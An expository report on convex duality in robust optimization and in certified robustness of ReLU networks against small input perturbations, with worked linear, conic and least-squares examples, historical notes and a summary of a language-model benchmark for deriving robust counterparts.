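# Convex duality in robust optimization and in certified neural network defenses

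## Worst-case constraints, dual problems and ReLU networks

Robust optimization seeks a decision that stays acceptable for every value that uncertain data might take within a given set. Convex duality pairs an optimization problem with a second problem, its dual, whose solutions bound the value of the first. Operations researchers have long combined the two to plan under uncertainty. From 2017, machine-learning researchers reused the combination to prove that small changes to an image cannot change a neural network's classification of it. Both groups needed a finite computation to check a requirement that must hold for infinitely many data values.

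### The uncertain constraint and its worst case

Suppose a factory plans to make $x_1$ tonnes of one product and $x_2$ tonnes of another. A tonne of the first takes $a_1$ hours on a machine, a tonne of the second takes $a_2$ hours, and the machine is free for 9 hours, so the plan has to satisfy $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 \le 9$. Nobody knows $a_1$ and $a_2$ exactly. The engineers know only that both are nonnegative, that $a_1 \le 3$ and $a_2 \le 2$, and that $a_1 + a_2 \le 4$. The pairs $(a_1, a_2)$ that meet these conditions form the uncertainty set $U$, and the uncertain constraint, in general form, is

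$$a^\top x \le b \quad \text{for all } a \in U .$$

Here $x$ is the vector of decision variables, and $a^\top x = \sum_i a_i x_i$. The robust counterpart of an optimization problem requires every constraint to hold for all data in the uncertainty set. An uncertain cost can be handled as another such constraint by minimizing a new variable $t$ and requiring the cost to be at most $t$ for all data in the set.

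Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2007), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, contrast robust optimization with stochastic optimization, which starts from a probability distribution over the data, and with sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the objective value of a solution already found changes when the data change slightly. A robust solution is protected in advance, but only against data in $U$.

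As written, the constraint is an infinite list of ordinary constraints, one for each point of $U$. A single inequality is equivalent to the whole list:

$$\max_{a \in U} \; a^\top x \le b .$$

Every value of $a^\top x$ is at most $b$ exactly when the largest value is. (The set must be closed and bounded, so that a largest value exists.) The maximization on the left is the inner problem, in which the plan $x$ stays fixed and only the data $a$ vary. For the plan $x = (2, 2)$, the inner problem is to maximize $2a_1 + 2a_2$. The maximum is 8 hours, reached for instance at $a = (3, 1)$, so the plan is robust with an hour to spare.

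The equivalence alone does not make the robust counterpart easy to solve, because finding the optimal robust plan requires comparing many values of $x$, each with its own maximization problem. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that the structure of this inner maximization determines how hard the whole robust problem is.

### Primal and dual

In the factory example the inner problem is a linear program, which means that the objective and all the constraints are linear. Write the uncertainty set as $Da \le d$, with one row of the matrix $D$ for each inequality. The inner problem, now the primal problem, and its dual are

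$$\text{primal: } \max_a \{\, x^\top a : Da \le d \,\} \qquad\qquad \text{dual: } \min_p \{\, d^\top p : D^\top p = x,\; p \ge 0 \,\}.$$

Each entry of $p$, a multiplier, is a nonnegative weight on one of the inequalities that describe $U$. If the weighted inequalities add up to $x^\top a$ on the left, then their right-hand sides add up to a ceiling on $x^\top a$:

$$x^\top a = p^\top D a \le p^\top d .$$

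This line proves weak duality, the fact that any feasible point of the dual gives a valid bound on the primal optimum. In the factory, weights of 2 on $a_1 \le 3$ and 2 on $a_2 \le 2$ give an upper bound of $6 + 4 = 10$ hours. A weight of 2 on $a_1 + a_2 \le 4$ alone gives 8. The conditions $a_1, a_2 \ge 0$ have weight zero in both cases. Since the true maximum is 8, no choice of weights can give a tighter bound.

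The duality gap is the difference between the primal optimum and the best dual bound, and strong duality means that this gap is zero. According to Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization*, strong duality holds for linear programs except when the primal and the dual are both infeasible. Strong duality lets a robust planner replace the inner maximum with a minimum over $p$, which is at most $b$ if any feasible $p$ has $d^\top p \le b$. The planner can then choose $p$ and $x$ together under finitely many constraints. Researchers call a robust counterpart tractable when they can write it this way as a finite convex program of moderate size.

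Weights work beyond the linear case too. To maximize $f(a)$ subject to $g_i(a) \le 0$, attach a weight $\lambda_i \ge 0$ to each constraint and compute

$$h(\lambda) = \max_a \Big[ f(a) - \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i(a) \Big],$$

where $a$ is now free to violate the constraints. At any $a$ that obeys them, the subtracted terms are zero or negative, so the bracket is at least $f(a)$. Hence $h(\lambda)$ is at least the primal optimum. The dual problem is to find the weights that make $h$ smallest.

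That argument does not require convexity. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and a function is concave if its graph never dips below the segment between any two points on the graph. A maximization problem is convex if its objective is concave and its feasible set is convex. Boyd and Vandenberghe stress that weak duality holds for both convex and nonconvex problems, and that the dual is convex even when the primal is not. Strong duality can fail, but it usually holds for convex problems. A common sufficient condition for them, due to Slater, is that some feasible point satisfies all the nonlinear inequalities strictly.

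Nonconvex problems often have a duality gap. One example is the problem of dividing three computers, each linked to the other two, into two groups so as to cut as many links as possible. No division cuts more than 2 of the 3 links, but the best dual bound is 2.25.

### Bounds from the safe side and from the unsafe side

For the earlier plan $x = (2, 2)$, we can put weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 on the three upper limits of the uncertainty set. The left side of the weighted sum is still $2a_1 + 2a_2$, and the right side gives an upper bound of $1.5 + 1 + 6 = 8.5$ hours. These weights are not optimal, but they prove that the plan never needs more than 9 hours, and anyone can check the proof by addition.

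A trial point of the primal cannot prove a plan safe unless it is known to be the worst point in $U$. At $a = (2, 1)$ the plan takes 6 hours, which is well within the limit, but this does not show whether the plan stays within the limit at the other points of $U$. A trial point can, however, prove that a plan fails. If the machine were available for only 7 hours, the point $(3, 1)$ would show that the plan exceeds the limit.

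Duality is useful in this subject because a poor dual solution still gives a valid guarantee, though a less precise one, whereas a poor primal solution can make an unsafe decision look safe. For neural networks, the primal solutions come from attacks, which search for a small change to the input that makes the network err. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, warn that the result of a particular attack may be far from the worst case, so a network can seem robust until somebody tries a stronger attack.

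### Cones and dual norms

Many uncertainty sets have curved boundaries, and their inner problems require a wider class of programs than linear programs. A convex cone is a convex set that contains every nonnegative multiple of each of its points. *Conic optimization* (Udell, 2025) defines a cone program as the problem of minimizing $c^\top x$ subject to $b - Ax \in K$ for some convex cone $K$. If $K$ is the set of vectors without negative entries, this is a linear program.

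The second-order cone consists of the pairs $(v, t)$ in which the Euclidean length of $v$ is at most $t$. The vector $(3, 4)$ has length 5, so the cone contains the pair $((3, 4), 5)$ but not $((3, 4), 4.9)$. Second-order cone programs can therefore include constraints such as $2x_1 + \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2} \le 10$.

The variable in a semidefinite program is a symmetric matrix $X$ that must be positive semidefinite, meaning $v^\top X v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. A two-by-two matrix with ones on the diagonal and $r$ off the diagonal is positive semidefinite exactly when $-1 \le r \le 1$. In the example of the three computers, if $s_i = 1$ or $s_i = -1$ records the group of computer $i$, the matrix with entries $X_{ij} = s_is_j$ is positive semidefinite, has ones on its diagonal and has rank one. Dropping the rank condition turns the problem into a semidefinite program. Its optimum has $-\tfrac12$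 in every off-diagonal entry, which corresponds to no actual grouping, and its value is the 2.25 found above. Udell notes that the semidefinite program is tight when its solution has rank one.

Duality also holds for cone programs, but the multipliers must lie in the dual cone rather than be nonnegative numbers. The dual cone is the set of all $y$ whose inner product with every element of $K$ is nonnegative. Each of the three cones above is its own dual. Strong duality needs a condition such as Slater's, which linear programs do not require.

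The dual norm of $v$ with respect to a norm $\|\cdot\|$ is the value of a simple inner problem, maximizing $u^\top v$ over all $u$ with $\|u\| \le 1$. For $v = (3, -4)$, the maximum is $3 + 4 = 7$ if each entry of $u$ may range from $-1$ to $1$, and 5 if $u$ may range over the disc of radius 1. In general, the dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm (the largest absolute entry) is the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of absolute entries), and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. So if the input of a linear function with coefficients $v$ can move a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ in the original norm, the largest possible increase in the function is $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of $v$.

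### Networks, margins and certificates

A ReLU network is a neural network that alternates linear maps with the rectified linear unit, the function that keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one by zero. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, write a network with $k$ layers as

$$\hat z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i, \qquad z_i = \max\{\hat z_i, 0\},$$

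where $z_1$ is the input, the matrices $W_i$ and vectors $b_i$ are the weights that training sets, and the last vector $\hat z_k$ contains one score for each class. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. The letter $x$ changes its role at this point: in the literature on networks it denotes the input, which belongs to the uncertain data, while the weights take the place of the decision variables.

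The usual uncertainty set is the $\ell_\infty$ ball

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{\tilde x : |\tilde x_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}.$$

For an image, this means each pixel may change by at most $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) acknowledge that the ball is a proxy, since imperceptible changes are hard to define formally. A proof about the ball does not cover rotations, blurs or lighting changes that take the image outside it.

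Let $y$ be the right class and $j$ a wrong one. The margin $m_j(\tilde x) = f_j(\tilde x) - f_y(\tilde x)$ is the wrong class's score minus the right class's score. The input $x$ is robust if the largest margin over the ball is negative for every wrong class $j$, so there is one inner maximization problem for each wrong class. A certificate is a proof of robustness, usually a negative upper bound on each of these margins. The rest of this report uses this sign convention, as do Dvijotham and colleagues and Raghunathan and colleagues. Wong and Kolter reverse the subtraction, so they minimize the margin and certify when a lower bound is positive, but the test is equivalent.

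A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to defeat a careless attack. Let its margin be

$$m(\tilde x) = \max(\tilde x, 0) - 2\max(\tilde x - 0.5,\, 0) - 0.4,$$

with $x = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. At the centre of the interval and at both ends the margin is $-0.4$, and somebody who tried only these three points would believe the input robust. At $\tilde x = 0.5$ the margin is $+0.1$, and the network errs.

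Attacks also give a misleading measure of the loss during training. Adversarial training fits the weights to the inputs that an attack finds, so it minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Raghunathan and colleagues object that this bound understates the loss most for weights where the attack is weak, which can draw the optimizer towards those weights. Minimizing an upper bound instead steers the optimizer away from weights where the bound is loose, because a loose upper bound overstates the loss. Their concern had some support at the time. Wong and Kolter recall that attackers had broken many of the defenses submitted to a then-recent machine-learning conference before its review period ended.

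Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a stated $\varepsilon$. If a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, an attack fools it on 150 of these, and a verifier certifies 700, then certified accuracy is 70% and the true robust accuracy lies between 70% and 80%. The remaining 100 correctly classified images may or may not be robust, but certified accuracy counts them as failures. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, bounded the robust error of their networks from both sides in this way.

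### Where exactness can fail

A reformulation or relaxation is exact when its optimal value equals that of the original problem. A dual computation may give an inexact bound on the worst case for three reasons: the inner problem may not be concave, the computation may stop before reaching the dual optimum, or a larger convex set may have replaced the true one. Each of these raises the upper bound, so the method may fail to certify a robust input but never certifies one that is not robust. Dvijotham and colleagues call such a method sound but incomplete.

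The margin of a ReLU network is in general not a concave function of the input, so Slater's condition does not guarantee a zero duality gap. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that finding the margin's exact maximum is NP-hard, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Salman and colleagues report that Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017, could take several hours on one example for a network with 300 neurons. The gap can still be zero without concavity. For example, Bertsimas and colleagues report that the robust version of a convex quadratic constraint, whose inner problem maximizes a convex function, still becomes a semidefinite program when the uncertainty set is a single ellipsoid. The robust version is NP-hard when the set is polyhedral.

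Researchers often choose not to solve the dual problem to optimality. Wong and Kolter set the free dual variables by a formula, which gives a bound from one backward pass without a solver. Dvijotham and colleagues improve the multipliers step by step and can stop at any step with a valid bound. More computation recovers the tightness lost this way, just as better weights in the factory example bring 8.5 hours down to 8.

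A relaxation is an easier problem over a larger feasible set, so its maximum is an upper bound on the true one. If that set is too large, the bound can be too loose to certify a robust input, however well the dual is solved. In the small network above, changing the constant from $-0.4$ to $-0.6$ makes the worst margin $-0.1$, so the input is robust. Suppose a verifier replaces the first ReLU with the straight line $(\tilde x + 1)/2$, which lies on or above it over the whole interval. The bound becomes $0.75 - 0.6 = +0.15$, and the verifier cannot certify the input. Salman and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, strong duality holds for a broad family of relaxed network problems, so any looseness left at the dual optimum comes from the relaxation.

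Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015) explain in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* that, for constraints linear in the data, the uncertainty set can be replaced by its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, because the maximum of a linear function is the same over both sets. For constraints that are nonlinear in the data, the replacement can rule out valid solutions. For example, let the data value $a$ be either $-1$ or $1$, and require $x \le a^2$. The choice $x = 1$ satisfies the constraint in both cases, but the convex hull also contains $a = 0$, where $x = 1$ violates it.

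## 1973 to 1999: robust linear constraints become finite programs

### One coefficient at a time

The first robust linear programs did not need duality. In 1973 Allen Soyster published a short note on linear programs with constraints $Ax \le b$ and $x \ge 0$ in which the columns of $A$ are uncertain. Column $j$, written $A_j$, lists how much of each resource one unit of product $j$ uses. Soyster let each column vary within a convex set $K_j$ of its own and required

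$$\sum_j x_j A_j \le b \quad \text{for all } A_j \in K_j .$$

As Ben-Tal and Nemirovski recount in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* (1999), Soyster showed that this requirement is equivalent to an ordinary linear program in which every entry of $A$ takes the largest value it can have in its column's set. The columns vary independently and no $x_j$ is negative, so each row's total is largest when every coefficient is at its maximum. J. E. Falk extended this work a few years later.

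The result is easy to compute, but it can be very conservative. In the factory of the previous section, the condition $a_1 + a_2 \le 4$ links coefficients from two columns, so a column-wise model cannot express it. Such a model computes a worst case of 10 hours for the plan $x = (2,2)$ and rejects it, although the true worst case is 8 hours.

When few coefficients are uncertain, the caution may worsen the optimal value only slightly. *Quantitative Risk Management Using Robust Optimization* (Delage, 2024) gives the example of a drug company that extracts an active agent from two raw materials. The plan optimal for the estimated yields earns \$8,820, but its profit falls to \$6,889 if the material it uses yields 2% less than estimated. A plan that allows for yields 0.5% lower in one material and 2% lower in the other guarantees a profit of \$8,295.

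### From columns to rows

In the late 1990s Ben-Tal and Nemirovski attached the uncertainty to rows instead, giving each constraint $a_i^\top x \le b_i$ its own uncertainty set $U_i$ for the whole vector $a_i$. The set could therefore exclude cases where all the coefficients take their worst values at once. The inner problem, maximizing $a_i^\top x$ over $a_i \in U_i$, can then no longer be solved by taking the largest value of each coefficient.

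Treating each row separately also has a drawback when the data of different constraints are linked. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give the constraints $a_{11}x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$ and $x_1 + a_{22}x_2 \ge 1$, with $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and $x \ge 0$. The uncertain coefficients lie between $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$ and always sum to 2. For any such pair, at least one coefficient is 1 or more, so either $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ is feasible. But no single $x$ is feasible for all pairs, because the first constraint forces $x_1 = 0$ when $a_{11} = \tfrac12$ and the second forces $x_2 = 0$ when $a_{22} = \tfrac12$. They prove that no such gap occurs if the rows vary independently and all feasible solutions lie in a common bounded set, so the robust optimal value equals the worst optimal value over the individual data values.

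Hardly anyone worked on robust optimization between Soyster's note and this revival. Delage and Iancu (2015), in *Robust Multistage Decision Making*, attribute the slow adoption to the conservatism of the column-wise model. Bertsimas and colleagues add that the revival coincided with faster computers and interior-point methods, algorithms that approach an optimum through the interior of the feasible set. The simplex method, the standard tool of the earlier period, solves only linear programs, whereas interior-point methods also solve second-order cone and semidefinite programs efficiently. This mattered because Ben-Tal and Nemirovski preferred ellipsoidal uncertainty sets, which turn linear constraints into second-order cone constraints.

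The lack of solvers can be only part of the explanation. A row-wise set with flat sides leads to a linear program, and the duality theorem needed to derive it dates from the 1940s. Pessimism about problems with infinitely many constraints probably also played a part. In *Robust Convex Optimization* (1998), Ben-Tal and Nemirovski remark that such problems are often hard to solve efficiently by numerical methods, even when they are convex, and they made converting them into explicit finite programs the main goal of the paper.

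They also illustrated the need for robust solutions with a cantilever arm made of thin bars, designed to be as stiff as possible under one expected load. A different force, ten times smaller than that load, could make the arm's compliance (the energy it stores when it deforms, a measure of its weakness) more than 3,000 times larger. A robust design kept the compliance at about 1.003 under any such small force, and its compliance under the expected load was only 0.24% higher than the original design's.

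### The derivation for a polyhedron

Suppose the coefficients depend on a vector $z$ of uncertain quantities through $a = \bar a + Fz$, where $\bar a$ holds the nominal values and $F$ is a known matrix. The uncertainty set is a nonempty, bounded polyhedron $\{z : Dz \le d\}$. The constraint is

$$(\bar a + Fz)^\top x \le b \quad \text{for all } z \text{ with } Dz \le d .$$

Gorissen and colleagues set out the standard derivation in three steps. Begin by isolating the inner maximum:

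$$\bar a^\top x + \max_z \{\, (F^\top x)^\top z : Dz \le d \,\} \le b .$$

Next, replace the maximum by its dual minimum. Linear programming duality makes the two equal, and the multipliers are called $y$ from here on:

$$\bar a^\top x + \min_y \{\, d^\top y : D^\top y = F^\top x,\; y \ge 0 \,\} \le b .$$

Finally, drop the word "min" and let the planner choose $y$ along with $x$:

$$\bar a^\top x + d^\top y \le b, \qquad D^\top y = F^\top x, \qquad y \ge 0 .$$

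These conditions are linear in $x$ and $y$ together, because $x$ multiplies only known numbers.

The last step is valid because, as in the factory example, the constraint requires only one feasible $y$ with a small enough value, which need not be optimal. Delage calls such a $y$ a certificate that $x$ is robust. Weak duality implies that every $x$ with a certificate is robust, and strong duality implies the converse.

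The step fails if the inequality is reversed. If a planner wanted the worst case to be at least $b$, the dual minimum would have to be at least $b$, so every feasible $y$ would need a value of at least $b$. Finding one such $y$ would not be enough, because another might have a smaller value. The planner would again face infinitely many conditions, now one for each feasible $y$. The usual robust constraint that $a^\top x \ge b$ for all $a$ does not have this problem. Its inner problem is a minimum and its dual is a maximum, so one feasible dual vector with a value of at least $b$ is enough.

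### A worked example

Consider the constraint

$$(2+p)x_1 + (1+q)x_2 \le 10$$

for all $p, q \ge 0$ with $p + 2q \le 2$ and $p \le 1$, where $x_1, x_2 \ge 0$. The nominal values are $p = q = 0$. The inner problem is to maximize $px_1 + qx_2$. Put a multiplier $y_1$ on $p + 2q \le 2$ and $y_2$ on $p \le 1$. Since $p$ and $q$ are nonnegative, the multipliers need only cover the coefficients $x_1$ and $x_2$, not match them exactly, so the dual has inequalities where the general derivation has equations. The counterpart is

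$$2x_1 + x_2 + 2y_1 + y_2 \le 10, \quad y_1 + y_2 \ge x_1, \quad 2y_1 \ge x_2, \quad y_1, y_2 \ge 0 .$$

At $x = (1,3)$ the nominal left side is 5. The multipliers that add the least are $y = (1.5, 0)$, which add 3, so the left side is 8 in the worst case and the plan is robust. The worst case occurs at $p = 0$, $q = 1$.

At $x = (3,1)$ the nominal left side is 7, below the limit of 10. The multipliers must now satisfy $y_1 \ge 0.5$ and $y_1 + y_2 \ge 3$, and the smallest amount they can add is 3.5, at $y = (0.5, 2.5)$. The left side reaches 10.5 at $p = 1$, $q = 0.5$, so the plan is not robust.

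Reversing the inequality can lead to a false conclusion. In the same example, at $x = (1,3)$, the vector $y = (3,0)$ is also feasible for the dual and brings the left side to 11, but the worst case is 8. A left side of at least 10 therefore does not prove that the worst case is at least 10.

A model that treated each coefficient separately would allow $p = 1$ and $q = 1$ together. It would compute a left side of 10.5 for the plan $x = (2.5, 1.5)$ and reject it, although the actual worst case is 9.75.

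### How large the finite program is

If $D$ has $m$ rows and $z$ has $L$ entries, the derivation replaces one robust constraint with one inequality, $L$ equations and $m$ sign conditions, and adds $m$ variables. Each robust constraint has its own multipliers, so a problem with $J$ such constraints gains $Jm$ variables and $JL$ equations.

The alternative to dualizing is to list the vertices of the uncertainty set. A linear function reaches its maximum over a bounded polyhedron at a vertex, so one ordinary constraint per vertex is enough. In the worked example the set has four vertices, and listing them is as easy as dualizing. With 30 uncertain quantities, each in its own interval, the set has 60 inequalities but $2^{30}$ vertices, more than a billion. Dualizing adds only 60 variables and 30 equations. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski dismissed listing scenarios because even simple sets would need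 an "unrealistically huge number" of them.

Some sets have fewer vertices than inequalities. The set of vectors whose absolute entries sum to at most 1 has only $2L$ vertices, while its direct description takes $2^L$ inequalities. Delage notes that if the engineers have a short list of scenarios, they can simply write one constraint for each.

Gorissen and colleagues also describe a method that avoids the dual. It solves the problem for a few scenarios, searches for data that make the resulting plan fail, adds these data to the scenarios, and repeats. The method often finishes after a few rounds, and it can be faster than reformulation even for polyhedral uncertainty sets. However, the plan may be unsafe if the search misses the worst data.

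### Cones and the ellipsoid's norm term

For a curved uncertainty set, replace $Dz \le d$ by the condition $d - Dz \in K$, where $K$ is a closed convex cone. The multiplier vector $y$ now has to lie in the dual cone $K^*$. By definition $y^\top(d - Dz) \ge 0$ for every allowed $z$, and if $D^\top y = F^\top x$ this gives

$$(F^\top x)^\top z = y^\top D z \le d^\top y .$$

The counterpart therefore looks the same as before, except that $y \in K^*$ takes the place of $y \ge 0$.

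Equality of the two optima now needs Slater's condition, which here asks for some $z$ that places $d - Dz$ in the interior of $K$. For a bounded uncertainty set, the condition also ensures that some $y$ attains the dual minimum. Dropping the "min" requires this, because a value that the multipliers only approach does not supply a vector to write into the program. Take the set $\{z : z^2 \le 0\}$, which contains only $z = 0$, and the constraint $xz \le 0$. Every $x$ satisfies it. With a weight $\gamma > 0$ on $z^2 \le 0$, however, the dual bound is

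$$\max_z\,(xz - \gamma z^2) = \frac{x^2}{4\gamma},$$

which comes as close to zero as anyone likes for large $\gamma$ but never reaches it unless $x = 0$. A planner who dropped the "min" here would accept only $x = 0$.

Ellipsoids with a nonempty interior satisfy the condition. Let the coefficients be $\bar a + z$ with $z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z \le 1$, where $\Sigma$ is a positive definite matrix that sets the ellipsoid's shape and size. Delage derives the counterpart by placing a weight $\gamma > 0$ on the quadratic constraint and maximizing

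$$x^\top z - \gamma\,(z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z - 1)$$

over all $z$. Setting the gradient to zero gives $z = \Sigma x / (2\gamma)$, and the value there is $x^\top \Sigma x/(4\gamma) + \gamma$. The best weight is $\gamma = \tfrac12\sqrt{x^\top \Sigma x}$, which makes both terms equal to half the square root. The counterpart is

$$\bar a^\top x + \sqrt{x^\top \Sigma x} \le b ,$$

a single second-order cone constraint without any remaining multiplier. If $(p,q)$ in the worked example ranged over the disc of radius 1 around zero, the extra term would be the Euclidean length of $x$. The plan $(3,1)$ would then have a worst case of $7 + \sqrt{10}$, about 10.16, and would still fail.

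The norm term can also be interpreted statistically, which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give as a reason to choose ellipsoids. If the coefficients are random with mean $\bar a$ and covariance matrix $V$, then $a^\top x$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{x^\top V x}$. With $\Sigma = \theta^2 V$, the robust constraint requires the mean of $a^\top x$ plus $\theta$ standard deviations to stay within the limit, much like an engineer's three-sigma rule.

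### The common uncertainty sets

Bertsimas and Sim later proposed a polyhedral set that limits how many coefficients may deviate at once. In its norm form, each entry of $z$ has absolute value at most $\rho$, and the absolute values sum to at most a budget $\Gamma$. With $\rho = 1$ and an integer $\Gamma$, the safeguard is the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest absolute entries of $F^\top x$. If those entries are 5, 3 and 1 and $\Gamma = 2$, the safeguard is 8, compared with 9 for the full box.

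The table lists the counterparts of $(\bar a + Fz)^\top x \le b$. All are from Gorissen and colleagues except the one for the budget set, which is from the Stanford CME 307 lecture slides *Dynamic Robust Optimization + Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025).

| Uncertainty set | Values of $z$ | Robust counterpart | Problem class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | $\lVert z\rVert_\infty \le \rho$ | $\bar a^\top x + \rho\lVert F^\top x\rVert_1 \le b$ | Linear program |
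| Polyhedron | $Dz \le d$ | $\bar a^\top x + d^\top y \le b,\; D^\top y = F^\top x,\; y \ge 0$ | Linear program |
| Ellipsoid | $\lVert z\rVert_2 \le \rho$ | $\bar a^\top x + \rho\lVert F^\top x\rVert_2 \le b$ | Second-order cone program |
| Budget set | $\lVert z\rVert_\infty \le \rho,\; \lVert z\rVert_1 \le \Gamma$ | $\bar a^\top x + \rho\lVert y\rVert_1 + \Gamma\lVert F^\top x - y\rVert_\infty \le b$ | Linear program |
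| General cone (Slater's condition holds) | $d - Dz \in K$ | $\bar a^\top x + d^\top y \le b,\; D^\top y = F^\top x,\; y \in K^*$ | Conic program |

The problem classes assume that the rest of the problem is linear. A few extra variables turn the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms into linear inequalities. The budget row splits $F^\top x$ into $y$, whose contribution is bounded using the box limit, and the remainder $F^\top x - y$, whose contribution is bounded using the budget. For entries 5, 3 and 1 and a budget of 2, choosing $y = (2,0,0)$ leaves $(3,3,1)$ and gives $2 + 2 \cdot 3 = 8$, which equals the worst case, $5 + 3$.

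An investment example from Delage shows how much the choice of uncertainty set can matter. An investor divides money among 150 stocks, and the stocks with higher expected returns also carry more risk. With a box, every stock can have its worst return at once, so diversifying doesn't help. The robust solution puts everything into the safest stock and guarantees a return of 12.67%. With a budget of four deviations, the robust portfolio has an expected return of 18.62% and guarantees 17.38% as long as no more than four returns go badly wrong.

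### Language models that derive the counterpart

People still do many of these derivations by hand. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do them instead. Each problem in its main task is a linear program written in LaTeX, with a box, budget or polyhedral set assigned to its uncertain rows. The model must write the finite counterpart. A stronger model then turns the answer into code for a solver to run, and the answer counts as correct if the optimal value agrees with a reference value to within $10^{-4}$.

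AutoREM gives a language model a text file of advice that another language model compiled from failed attempts at training problems. It keeps an edit to the file only if the model still solves a sample of problems that it solved before. The tests used 64 random problems with two to five decision variables, 32 hard ones modelled on observed errors of the base model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 32 larger ones with six or seven variables. The base model alone solved 87.5%, 70.8% and 76.0% of the three sets. With the final advice file, which had eight entries, it solved 97.4%, 94.8% and 85.4%. On 32 further problems described in ordinary language, AutoREM reached 81.3%, compared with 75.0% for the best competing method.

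These rates are averages over three runs on small test sets, so the gain on the larger problems amounts to about three problems out of 32. The base model's low score on the hard set is partly by design. The scoring can also miss a wrongly derived constraint, because one that does not bind at the optimum leaves the optimal value unchanged. The reference values came from RSOME, an existing software package that solves such robust models directly, so RSOME is more dependable for a planner who already has a model in formal notation and needs only the numbers. Language models are more useful when the problem is stated in prose or when someone wants the counterpart written out.

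Some of the errors behind the one-in-seven failure rate on problems with six or seven variables can be detected with little computation. Once the program has produced a plan $x$, the planner can fix $x$ and solve the original inner problem for each constraint, which exposes any plan that is not robust. This test does not reveal a counterpart that is too strict, because its plan is safe but costs more than necessary. All the counterparts in the main task are linear programs, and Chen and colleagues leave conic ones to future work.

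## 1997 to 2015: quadratic, conic and nonlinear constraints

### Least squares with uncertain data

A least-squares problem asks for the vector $x$ that makes the residual $Ax - b$ as short as possible, for instance when someone fits a line to measurements. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, let both $A$ and $b$ contain bounded errors and minimized the longest residual that these errors could cause. Collect the errors in one matrix $\Delta = [\Delta A \;\; \Delta b]$. The uncertainty set contains every $\Delta$ whose Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most $r$. The inner problem is

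$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_F \le r} \; \|(A + \Delta A)x - (b + \Delta b)\|_2 .$$

Length is a convex function, so this problem maximizes a convex function, and the usual guarantee of a zero duality gap does not cover it. It still has a closed form. Write $w = (x, -1)$, a vector of length $\sqrt{1 + \|x\|_2^2}$. The perturbed residual is $Ax - b + \Delta w$, and $\Delta w$ is never longer than $r\|w\|_2$, so by the triangle inequality the maximum is at most $\|Ax-b\|_2 + r\|w\|_2$. One error matrix reaches this bound. Let $q$ be the unit vector in the direction of $Ax - b$, and take $\Delta = r\,q w^\top / \|w\|_2$. Its Frobenius norm is $r$, and $\Delta w = r\|w\|_2\, q$ points the same way as the residual. The worst-case residual is therefore exactly

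$$\|Ax - b\|_2 + r\sqrt{1 + \|x\|_2^2} ,$$

and minimizing it is a second-order cone program. El Ghaoui and Lebret report that their algorithm costs about as much as one singular value decomposition of $A$, a standard matrix factorization.

Suppose two measurements of a single number $x$ give 1 and 3, so that $A = (1,1)^\top$ and $b = (1,3)^\top$. Ordinary least squares returns the average, $x = 2$, which has a worst residual of 2.53 when $r = 0.5$. The robust answer, about 1.68, has a worst residual of 2.46. It is closer to zero because $x$ multiplies the errors in $A$.

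Statisticians produce a similar shrinkage by Tikhonov regularization, which adds a penalty $\mu\|x\|_2^2$ to the squared residual and leaves the user to pick $\mu$. If the residual is not zero at the robust optimum, setting the gradient to zero shows that the robust answer is the Tikhonov answer for

$$\mu = \frac{r\,\|Ax-b\|_2}{\sqrt{1+\|x\|_2^2}} ,$$

about 0.38 in the example. As El Ghaoui and Lebret point out, a known error size thus determines the penalty.

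The closed form is exact only if the uncertainty set contains the worst $\Delta$. If $A$ must keep a structure, such as equal entries along each diagonal, the set may exclude that matrix, and the formula is then only an upper bound. El Ghaoui and Lebret show that the problem with structured errors can still be solved in polynomial time, but this requires a semidefinite program.

### The S-lemma

Let $F$ and $G$ be quadratic functions of a vector $u$, and suppose $G(u_0) > 0$ for some $u_0$. According to the S-lemma, $F(u) \ge 0$ holds at every $u$ with $G(u) \ge 0$ if and only if some number $\lambda \ge 0$ satisfies

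$$F(u) - \lambda G(u) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } u .$$

The "if" half is weak duality, since $F(u) \ge \lambda G(u) \ge 0$ wherever $G(u) \ge 0$. The "only if" half amounts to strong duality, although neither function needs to be convex or concave. Bertsimas and colleagues attribute this to hidden convexity.

We can assume that $F$ and $G$ have no linear or constant terms, since an extra coordinate absorbs these in the general case. The points $(G(u), F(u))$, over all vectors $u$, form a convex set in the plane. If $G(u) \ge 0$ always implies $F(u) \ge 0$, this set does not intersect the region where the first coordinate is nonnegative and the second is negative. That region is also convex, so a line through the origin separates the two sets. Hence there are numbers $\alpha, \beta \ge 0$, not both zero, with $\beta F(u) - \alpha G(u) \ge 0$ for all $u$. The point $u_0$ rules out $\beta =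 0$, so we can divide by $\beta$ to get $F(u) - \lambda G(u) \ge 0$ for all $u$, with $\lambda = \alpha/\beta$.

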